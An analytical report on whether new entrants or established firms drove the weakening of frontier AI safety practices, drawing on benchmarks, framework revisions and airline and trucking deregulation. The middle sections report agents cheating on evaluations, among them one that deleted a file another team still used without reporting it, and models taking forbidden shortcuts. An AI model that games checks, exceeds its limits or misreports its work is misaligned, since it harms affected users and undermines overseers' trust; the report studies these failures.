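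The scores record whether a commitment is present in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are missing because they had no framework to score, and including them would have lowered the median. Still, by the standards of a nuclear plant, Anthropic's score of 34 out of 100 is closer to the zero that a company with no framework would get than to full marks.

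### Whether thin process shows in behaviour

If safety processes work, companies with less extensive ones should have models that behave worse. Stanford's HELM project ran two sets of tests in 2025 that allow a rough check of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for how models handle many kinds of risky requests, from security threats to legal violations. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) includes HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The best possible score on both is 1.

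| Developer | Published framework by late 2025 | HELM AIR | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | yes | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alibaba | no | 0.79 | not tested |
| Google DeepMind | yes | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Meta | yes | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Z.ai | no | 0.55 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | no | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| xAI | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two companies with the most developed processes came out on top. Below them, having a framework tells the reader very little. Alibaba scored higher than Google without one, and xAI scored lower than all three Chinese companies despite having one. (The models also differ in age. DeepSeek's R1 was half a year older than Qwen3 and Grok 4.)

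xAI's result looks odd next to its own finding that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests. The likeliest explanation is that xAI tested requests that made a criminal purpose obvious. It trains its models to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent to do harm, and many dangerous questions don't. HELM may also have tested Grok 4 without the instructions that xAI added in August.

A newer comparison tests whether AI agents cheat when they work unsupervised. It is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, or ignores a limit it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was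 still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
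| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic built the seven models that cheated least. Ranking the companies by their best results gives roughly the order that the quality of their safety processes would predict, with xAI far behind. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not fit this pattern, because it cheated more than Grok despite coming from an established developer with a framework, a testing programme and years of published safety research.

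Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. A company's safety process, at least as outsiders can see it, therefore can't explain most of the variation. One reason may be that the frameworks deal mainly with weapons, hacking and loss of control, and contain little about cheating. Agents probably learn to cheat when their training rewards them for passing a check, whether or not they did the work. A company could take great care over biological weapons and still miss this. Flash is also Google's cheaper line, so it isn't an ideal match for a rival's flagship.

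The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little. A difference of 50 points is too large for these margins to explain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

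The companies rank differently again in other tests. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. FAR.AI, a safety research group, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that reliably got help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI tried, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak, which again placed Google near xAI.

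A model that rarely cheats on one test may still be dishonest on another. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes hacking exercises in which the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, taking forbidden shortcuts. When asked, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts as minimums because the AI monitor may have missed some cheating. The institute did not test any later entrants, so these results can't show whether xAI or DeepSeek would have done worse.

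Together, the tests support only the narrower claim that models from OpenAI and Anthropic behave better than the rest on most of these measures. The rest include models from Google, an established developer, so the results don't separate established firms from newer ones.

### Low on arrival or lower since

DeepSeek and Alibaba had little visible safety process when their models came near the frontier, and they have published somewhat more about safety since. Their effect on the industry's average therefore comes almost entirely from their entry. Mistral belongs with them, although it broke its promise on a framework after it entered. Moonshot has improved from a low base by filtering its training data.

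Meta and xAI each strengthened some safety practices and weakened others. Meta entered with real tests but no framework, disclosed less about Llama 4, and then wrote a fuller framework and kept its newest model closed. xAI entered with a draft framework that did not cover its own product, built filters and started publishing model cards within six months, and dropped its numerical limits within another ten months. A study of xAI through mid-2026 would find improvement if it started from the release of Grok 3, but if it started from August 2025, it would find that the company's promises had become harder to check.

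Whether a developer's safety practices were weak when it entered also depends on the comparison. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it had far fewer safety processes in place than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had at the time. It had more on paper than OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT in 2022. But Grok 3 was much more capable than the first ChatGPT, and xAI could have copied precautions that OpenAI had to develop itself.

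## Testing whether new entrants caused the loosening

A careless newcomer can lower an industry's average both through its own low score and by leading established developers to cut their precautions to keep up. The decomposition formula counts only the first effect as entry. In the earlier example, where three firms loosened as a careless fourth arrived, the formula attributed 10 points of the fall to within-firm change and 7.5 to entry. If the three loosened because the fourth arrived, entry caused the whole 17.5-point fall, but the scores would be the same.

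This second effect, induced loosening, is within-firm drift caused by the arrival of a less cautious competitor. Measuring it requires evidence of when and why firms loosened their practices, which an index of scores doesn't contain.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition can reduce caution. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

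A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × se/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n because each team wins one race in n. The gain and the cost balance at:

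s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, adding teams lowers s, the level of safety each team chooses. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous.

Information changes the result. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If they know everyone's, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

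| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is the middle row on the right, where only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

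AI developers know a lot about one another because they publish test results and can try each other's products, so the bottom row is the closest match to this industry. In that row, the leader's caution depends only on how close the second team is, so a newcomer makes the leader less careful only if it becomes a close second. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been trading the lead since 2024, so the model gives less support to the claim that newcomers induced loosening than its general result suggests.

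The model also fits the industry badly in other ways. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can do harm, whereas real developers release models every few months and criminals can misuse the second-best. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, and no customer or court punishes a careless one. All the teams start together and follow the same rule, so none can be a less cautious newcomer. Adding a team raises the risk because it is one more rival, however conscientious its staff. The model shows how sensible people could end up taking fewer precautions than any of them would like, but finding out whether newcomers had that effect on AI companies requires evidence of what those companies did.

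### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what other developers do. GovAI found that at least six of 13 organisations with frameworks in October 2025 compared their own risk with their rivals'.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. It says that if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

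Another passage in the same document, which received less attention, covers the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the safeguards for each OpenAI model that reaches a danger threshold. The group considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rival models that have crossed the same threshold. This is part of the normal review, and the duty to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly cover it. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to apply a lower standard without invoking the adjustment clause.

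Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the comparison into the ordinary decision in the same way. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security against theft if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. These passages don't require Google DeepMind to announce when a comparison changed its decision, or to keep stronger protections than the weakest rival. For models that speed up AI research, the framework applies the comparison to security but doesn't list it among the reasons for accepting weaker safeguards on release.

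Anthropic has reversed its clause on other developers. Version 2.2 of its policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The first version, from 2023, had let it lower safeguards only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments.

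Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) mostly uses rivals' behaviour to trigger duties. Anthropic must delay when it is ahead. It also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them, and delay until it can. Because this second duty depends on all of those competitors, a single newcomer that reaches that level without a convincing safety argument would end the duty, and Anthropic would not have to decide or announce anything.

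Meta's first framework did not explicitly allow the company to relax its requirements, but its "uniquely enable" test could have the same effect, because a model could avoid the critical category if a rival had already released one just as dangerous. The 2026 revision, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers any model that would "substantially contribute" to an attack, but keeps the older wording for one route into the critical category. For cyberattacks, Meta now compares its model with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's release no longer lowers the assessed risk of Meta's model.

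No company is known to have invoked one of these clauses. The GovAI brief mentions no case, and four months later Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI promised to announce it if it invoked its clause, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't. Google DeepMind's silence is weak evidence, because its comparison could affect a decision without the public knowing.

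### Small steps measured against a moving baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their clauses by arguing that safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally dangerous model is available without them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stresses that OpenAI would check the facts before using its clause and would remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

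GovAI accepts that the reasoning is intuitive but doubts that companies can apply it. A company would have to judge how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and companies struggle to judge either for their own models. Even if the company judged both correctly, misuse would stay at the same level only if criminals knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed, whatever a rival does. If a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

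GovAI also argues that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each company accepts any decision that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, the first decision could raise the total from 100 to 110, and the second from 110 to 121. After seven such increases the risk would have almost doubled, though each company could truthfully call its own contribution small.

OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, so its safeguards can't fall all the way to the rival's level. But the level it must stay above drops whenever a less careful developer arrives. GovAI contrasts the clauses with a principle from European transport regulation, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. That comparison sets a minimum, as does Anthropic's newer promise to match careful competitors.

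Companies also have a legal reason to leave the clauses alone. GovAI points out that a developer that recognises a danger, protects against it and then removes the protection would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Google was still keeping its most capable language models from the public. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to fast-track ethics reviews of new products. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release.

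That April, Bloomberg reported that the executive responsible for reviewing AI risks had overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. The executive replied that senior managers had made the decision and had approved only a limited experiment. Google did first release Bard through a waiting list in two countries.

This is the clearest case of a competitor's release changing how an established developer handled safety. The developer quickly changed its review process, reportedly because of the competitor. It is strong evidence that competition can loosen safety practice.

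It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because OpenAI counts as a newcomer only if the record begins before the end of 2022. It also happened before the transparency scores began, so it can't explain any of the fall in them.

### American developers after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a clearer newcomer than OpenAI, published R1 on 20 January 2025. About a week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched a research agent called deep research on 2 February but did not publish its system card until 25 February. The reports of hurried testing of o3 came out in April, and OpenAI added its competitor clause the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came soon after the reports of shorter testing.

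That sequence fits induced loosening, but most of it has another explanation. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week in the spring of 2024, well before R1. It released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, eleven days after R1, but it had announced in December that the model would arrive around the end of January. In the April framework, OpenAI justified faster testing by the pace of its own releases, which new reasoning techniques had made possible. It did mention the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models", but as a reason to share its safety work.

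The other developers' clauses fit the timing no better. Anthropic had widened its clause in October 2024, three months before R1. Google DeepMind published its first one on 4 February 2025, only 15 days after R1 but also just before a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month too.

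Anthropic mostly tightened its safety practice that spring. In March it added a threshold for models that could help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, and in May it switched on stronger safeguards, as its policy required. But about a week before switching them on, it narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it did this because its main threats didn't depend on insiders stealing the model, and it didn't mention any competitor.

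*Silent Revision* allows a rough test over a longer period. If entrants caused the weakening, it should have grown as more of them arrived. From the version-by-version counts in *Silent Revision*, one can calculate the share of existing commitments that each revision weakened, removed or moved:

| Revision | Date of new version | Share weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 64% |
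| OpenAI, first version to second | April 2025 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 52% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 81% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 15% |

Anthropic's share rose and Google DeepMind's fell, so the five revisions show no common trend. R1 can't have caused the first revision, which contains 47 of the 156 weakenings by established developers. But Meta and Mistral had come close to the frontier that July, so the table doesn't rule out newcomers in general as a cause.

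Meta responded more explicitly to the Chinese developers. In August 2026, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as essential to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta thus named newcomers as a reason for a decision that could reduce safety. But it had favoured open weights for years before R1, and whether it counts as an established developer is disputed.

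### Other reasons to loosen

Competition among the established firms explains at least as much of the record as newcomers do. Examples include Google's reaction to ChatGPT and OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-4o, after one week of testing, the day before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024. When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained to Time why the company had ended its pause commitment, he said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated the remark. Kaplan didn't name the competitors in it, and he could have meant OpenAI and Google as easily as DeepSeek or xAI.

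Government policy changed at almost the same time as R1 appeared. Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published the model. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Any loosening in the following months could be a response to R1 or to the change in policy, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. Anthropic included the political climate among its reasons for version 3.0, but it also noted that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, so there was government pressure both to loosen safety practice and to tighten it.

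Investors are harder to assess because they rarely state their demands in public. Developers that need billions of dollars for computing power have a reason to release products quickly even without new rivals. But a newcomer can also change what investors demand. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors reacted to the success of DeepSeek's R1. If backers then pressed American laboratories to move faster, the resulting loosening would still be an indirect effect of DeepSeek's entry. Some of the political pressure may be as well, since Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

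The best-documented alternative explanation for the loosening is that the early commitments didn't work. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. The company found that this schedule pushed its staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and changed the interval to six months in 2024. It had also promised tests with enough margin to cover a model trained with six times the computing power, but it had no reliable way to predict what such a model could do. Anthropic's own review found several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. A company would have had to fix rules like these even without competitors.

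Anthropic is still arguing in its own interest that it should have to do less. Its explanation is convincing for the testing schedule, where it described a specific fault. The explanation is less convincing for the pause, because a company may be able to keep a promise but find it burdensome, and how burdensome depends on what competitors are doing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, takes the broader view that specific commitments were a strategic mistake, according to Mowshowitz. If so, the established firms would have retreated from some of them regardless of who else entered the field.

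### How much induced loosening would change the answer

If newcomers caused a share f of the within-firm loosening, the total effect of entry is the entry effect plus f times the within-firm effect. When Meta is counted as an established firm, the within-firm effect on the frontier developers' transparency scores since May 2024 was −13.5 and the entry effect was −6.1.

| Share of loosening induced (f) | Total effect of entry | Share of the whole decline |
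|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | −7.5 | 38% |
| 0.27 | −9.7 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −12.9 | 66% |
| 1 | −19.6 | 100% |

If f, the share of the loosening that newcomers caused, exceeds about 0.27, entry accounts for more than half of the decline. This would overturn the finding that established firms were the main source.

Several other assumptions would lower that threshold. If the comparison starts in October 2023, or includes every company in the index, entry accounts for half the decline at an f of about 0.02. If Meta counts as a newcomer, entry accounts for at least half even with no induced loosening. If a harder questionnaire took five points off every score, the threshold would fall to 0.14.

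The evidence makes extreme values of f unlikely but doesn't determine f. A value near 1 is hard to believe because established firms were racing each other before DeepSeek arrived and some of the old rules were faulty. A value of exactly zero is also unlikely, given Altman's promise to speed up releases and the clauses that let developers take weaker rivals into account. But a fair-minded reader could easily accept 0.27, so the data can't show which source was larger.

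The −13.5 figure measures disclosure, but most of the evidence about causes concerns testing and promises. A developer might stop describing its training methods because a newcomer could copy them, yet still test as carefully as before. In that case, f would be higher for transparency than for safety practice as a whole.

New entrants could even reduce the loosening by making established firms more careful, as Anthropic may have done when OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed it in adopting safety frameworks. GovAI notes that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which gives a developer a reason to distinguish itself from a careless newcomer.

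Internal records would narrow the range of f the most. Dated logs of how long testers had with each model and when managers set or moved its release date would show whether testing time shrank after a particular rival's launch or was already shrinking. The Safety Advisory Group's reports would show how often OpenAI took other companies' models into account when it judged its own safeguards sufficient, and which companies those were. Employees, regulators or courts could disclose these records.

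Outsiders could also compare products within one company. DeepSeek competed hardest on price, so if its arrival caused the loosening, American developers should have cut testing more for their cheap models than for specialised products that DeepSeek didn't offer. A change in Washington or a faulty company-wide rule would probably have affected both kinds of product. Repeating the comparison around the arrivals of Meta and Mistral in July 2024 and xAI in February 2025 would help separate the effect of newcomers from that of other events in the week R1 was released.

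## How the same question was studied in airlines and trucking

American researchers studied a version of this question in the 1980s, and could measure safety by counting crashes. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled air fares and routes, and it had approved no new major airline for decades. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year began to remove those controls, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 did much the same for trucking. Many new companies entered, and the old ones had to compete with them on price. Air travel became 23% cheaper in real terms between 1977 and 1986, according to Moses and Savage's (1988) conference summary, *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*. Critics predicted that inexperienced newcomers would crash more often (the entry effect) and that established companies would skimp on maintenance and training (within-firm drift).

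The overall safety record still improved. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, found that established jet airlines had 5.28 accidents per million departures in 1970–78 and 2.42 in 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which poor maintenance would make more common, fell by 71%. But flying had been getting safer for decades, so these declines alone don't show whether deregulation slowed the improvement. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, projected the pre-1978 trend forward and found that later accident rates stayed close to it.

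### The death risk on new airlines

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, estimated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They calculated the fraction of passengers killed on each flight, added up the fractions and divided by the number of flights. A crash that killed everyone aboard therefore counted as 1, whatever the aircraft's size. The table converts their results, as Rose reports them, into expected deaths per 100 million passengers, each taking one randomly chosen flight.

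| Airlines | 1971–78 | 1979–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 (1 in 2.5 million) | 8.5 (1 in 11.8 million) |
| 19 new jet airlines | none | 115 (1 in 870,000) |
| All | 40 (1 in 2.5 million) | 13.5 (1 in 7.4 million) |

The decomposition formula also applies here if the established airlines count as one continuing firm. The within-firm effect is a fall of 31.5 and the entry effect is a rise of 5, so the newcomers, with only about 5% of the flights, offset about 16% of the improvement.

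Barnett and Higgins wrote that the new airlines had cut recent progress by nearly half. The two figures are compatible, because theirs matches a calculation in flights per death instead of deaths per flight. Without the newcomers, flights per death would have risen from 2.5 million to 11.8 million, but they reached only 7.4 million, which is 47% less progress. The choice of measure can therefore make the effect of entry look small or large.

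Both calculations assume that the established airlines would have been equally safe without deregulation. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article in favour of deregulation, objected that growth had given those airlines more flying experience, which may have made them safer. The Civil Aeronautics Board might also have let some newcomers in even without deregulation. But if competition from newcomers made the established airlines less safe than they would otherwise have been, the calculations leave out part of the harm, as similar calculations would for induced loosening among AI developers.

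The result also depends on very few crashes. An earlier version of the work, Higgins's thesis *Airline Safety: A Comparative Analysis* (1987), covered 17 new airlines with 1.67 million flights and three fatal accidents. Nearly all the risk comes from two of these accidents, an Air Florida crash in January 1982 that killed 70 of 74 passengers and a Midwest Express crash in September 1985 that killed all 31. People Express, the busiest of the new airlines, made more than half a million flights without a passenger death.

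Higgins calculated that if the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones, they would have had 0.158 major crashes on average. The chance of two or more would then have been about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the group's record. But Higgins acknowledged that the data were too sparse to show whether new airlines in general were dangerous or only a couple of them.

### Why another study found no difference

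By contrast, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, of the University of California at Berkeley, published a study of 25 new airlines in 1989. Using a regression, they found that knowing an airline was new did not significantly help to predict its accident rate between 1982 and 1985. Rose reports that the new airlines also did about as well as the old ones in a federal inspection programme. If anything, they seemed to spend more of their resources on maintenance than the large established airlines did.

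The likeliest reason for the disagreement is that Kanafani and Keeler counted all accidents, while Barnett and Higgins counted deaths. Most accidents kill nobody. In Oster and Zorn's classification, more than a quarter of accidents at established airlines after deregulation happened because someone had not fastened a seat belt before turbulence, which says little about how well the airline maintained its aircraft. Their figures for 1979–85 show how much the choice of measure matters:

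| Measure | Trunk (major) airlines | Local service airlines | Other jet airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Serious-injury accidents per million departures | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Minor accidents per million departures | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The "other" airlines, which include the newcomers, stand out only in their number of fatal accidents. They had three, when one would have been expected from the established airlines' record. Yet their passengers died at almost the same rate as those of the trunk airlines, which had few crashes but some very large ones. When an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, all 259 passengers died.

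Researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Oster and Zorn included Southwest and PSA, which had flown jets within a single state for years before 1978. Higgins left them out because their traffic had not grown fivefold, but kept Air Florida, whose traffic had. Oster and Zorn's accident rate implies about 3.3 million departures, roughly twice as many as Higgins counted, with the same number of fatal accidents. The difference in dates explains less of the gap between the two accident rates, since all three fatal accidents in Higgins's list happened between 1982 and 1985.

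Kanafani and Keeler's test could easily have missed a real difference in safety between new and established airlines, because accident rates varied so much among the 25 airlines. According to McKenzie, the newcomers' rate was higher on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. The economist William Evans studied 105 airlines and found that newcomers had less than half the accident rate of established ones, other things being equal. He suggested that inspectors had watched the newcomers more closely.

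### Profits and accidents at the same airline

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the within-firm mechanism by examining whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The model relates an airline's accident rate per departure to its operating margin the year before, adjusting for factors such as flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

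Rose compared each airline only with its own average, to check whether profit and safety were linked simply because good managers achieve both. The link became stronger, which supports Rasmussen's idea that financial pressure pushes an organisation towards the limit of safe operation. But the effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that the largest airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors might watch them more closely.

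These results don't show that deregulation caused drift, because that would also require an estimate of how deregulation affected profits. They are also hard to apply to AI developers. Some developers have made large losses while investors kept funding them, so a low margin may not put the same pressure on their safety budgets.

David Kennet's study of the histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines shows how hard it is to recognise drift from conduct alone. After deregulation the airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but Rose reports that the engines were no more likely to shut down. Someone who counted only workshop visits would have concluded that the airlines had become careless. It is similarly hard to tell whether OpenAI's shorter tests reflect drift, because the company says it has made testing more efficient.

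Some participants at the 1987 conference argued that airlines had once done more than the safety rules required, and that competition was wearing away this safety margin before any rise in accidents could reveal the loss. Moses and Savage thought the argument had some logic but could not be tested, because the data on near misses were too poor.

### New trucking firms

Trucking has far more firms and crashes than the airline industry, which makes differences easier to detect. Deregulation more than doubled the number of carriers. Corsi and Fanara (1988), in *Effects of New Entrants on Motor Carrier Safety*, found that new carriers had more accidents and that their accident rates fell quickly with time in business. In 1985, firms founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million vehicle miles, compared with 0.167 for firms founded in 1980 or 1981.

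Corsi and Fanara saw this as a learning curve. But survival could explain part of the difference, because the older group contained only firms that had lasted until 1985, and some of the worst may have closed by then. Corsi and Fanara also found no significant link between the newcomers' accidents and the safety violations that might be expected to cause them.

Moses and Savage expected the problem to fade as new firms became a smaller part of the industry after the first rush, but firms kept entering. In *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat*, a study for the federal truck-safety regulator, Wright (2000) counted about 508,500 registered carriers in September 1999, of which 90,500 had registered within the previous two years. Most of the newcomers had only one or two trucks.

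Federal researchers took longer to establish that newcomers crashed more. Truckinginfo's *Study Shows Safety Learning Curve for New Carriers* recounts that a 1998 study found far more violations among carriers with less than two years' experience, but no link between a carrier's age and its accident rate. Wright then used a system that scores carriers relative to one another, and found that 47.7% of new carriers had a deficient crash score, compared with 23.7% of experienced ones. The system gave crash scores only to carriers with at least two crashes, so it left out newcomers with one or none and may have made newcomers as a whole look worse than they were.

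More recent figures are harder to interpret. FCCR's *New Carriers See Increased Crash Rates, FMCSA Data Reveals* (2026) reports a steady increase in crashes among firms that entered since 2018. It also reports that monthly registrations doubled between 2019 and 2021. A growing group of firms will have more crashes even if their drivers are as safe as before.

### Checks on newcomers and small carriers

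The clearest improvement after a change in the rules came among commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes. In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, tightened the pilot, maintenance and training requirements for these airlines. Their deaths per million boardings fell from 2.65 in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Oster and Zorn found almost no change at the 20 largest commuter airlines, which had probably already met many of the new requirements. The rate fell from 13.32 to 4.08 at those outside the largest 50. An effective minimum standard should produce this pattern, but no similar group of airlines was exempt from the new rules to serve as a comparison.

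The FAA paid more attention to new airlines after the ValuJet crash of 11 May 1996. ValuJet was a low-fare airline that had begun flying in 1993 and grown very quickly. One of its aircraft caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had sent oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe. Federal investigators faulted the contractor, and they also faulted ValuJet for failing to supervise it and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

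The FAA had certified ValuJet before it carried a passenger, so a check on entry had not been enough. After the crash, the agency set up a national team to help examine new applicants and planned closer inspection of airlines in their first five years. Congress dropped the promotion of aviation from the agency's mission. Fatal crashes are too rare to show how much difference the closer inspection made. Oster (2012), looking back at deregulation, judged that new airlines did not have a large effect on safety, though the effect was still difficult to assess because the numbers were small.

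Truckers had faced a much lower barrier to entry, since a firm could start interstate work by registering and buying insurance. In 1999 Congress ordered safety reviews of new carriers. An official explanation, reproduced by the compliance company J. J. Keller, justifies the rule on the grounds that new carriers broke basic safety-management rules much more often than established ones and received less oversight. Since 2003 auditors have checked a new carrier's safety records, including driver and maintenance records, after it starts operating.

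Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2017), in *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program*, found that new carriers that completed the programme successfully had better safety records than those that failed. This suggests that the programme's audit can distinguish careful carriers from careless ones, but it doesn't show that the audit makes carriers more careful, because the successful ones might have been safer anyway. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing audited carriers with similar new carriers that had no audit. Cantor and colleagues also found that carriers that had entered before the programme existed were safer than the newcomers, so the audit had not closed the gap between them.

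### Where the comparison fails

The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can calculate a death risk for each developer. Airline researchers had millions of flights to study and still disagreed, because so few ended in a fatal crash. AI produces plenty of smaller failures, but the seat-belt injuries suggest that frequent minor accidents may be poor evidence of the risk of rare major ones.

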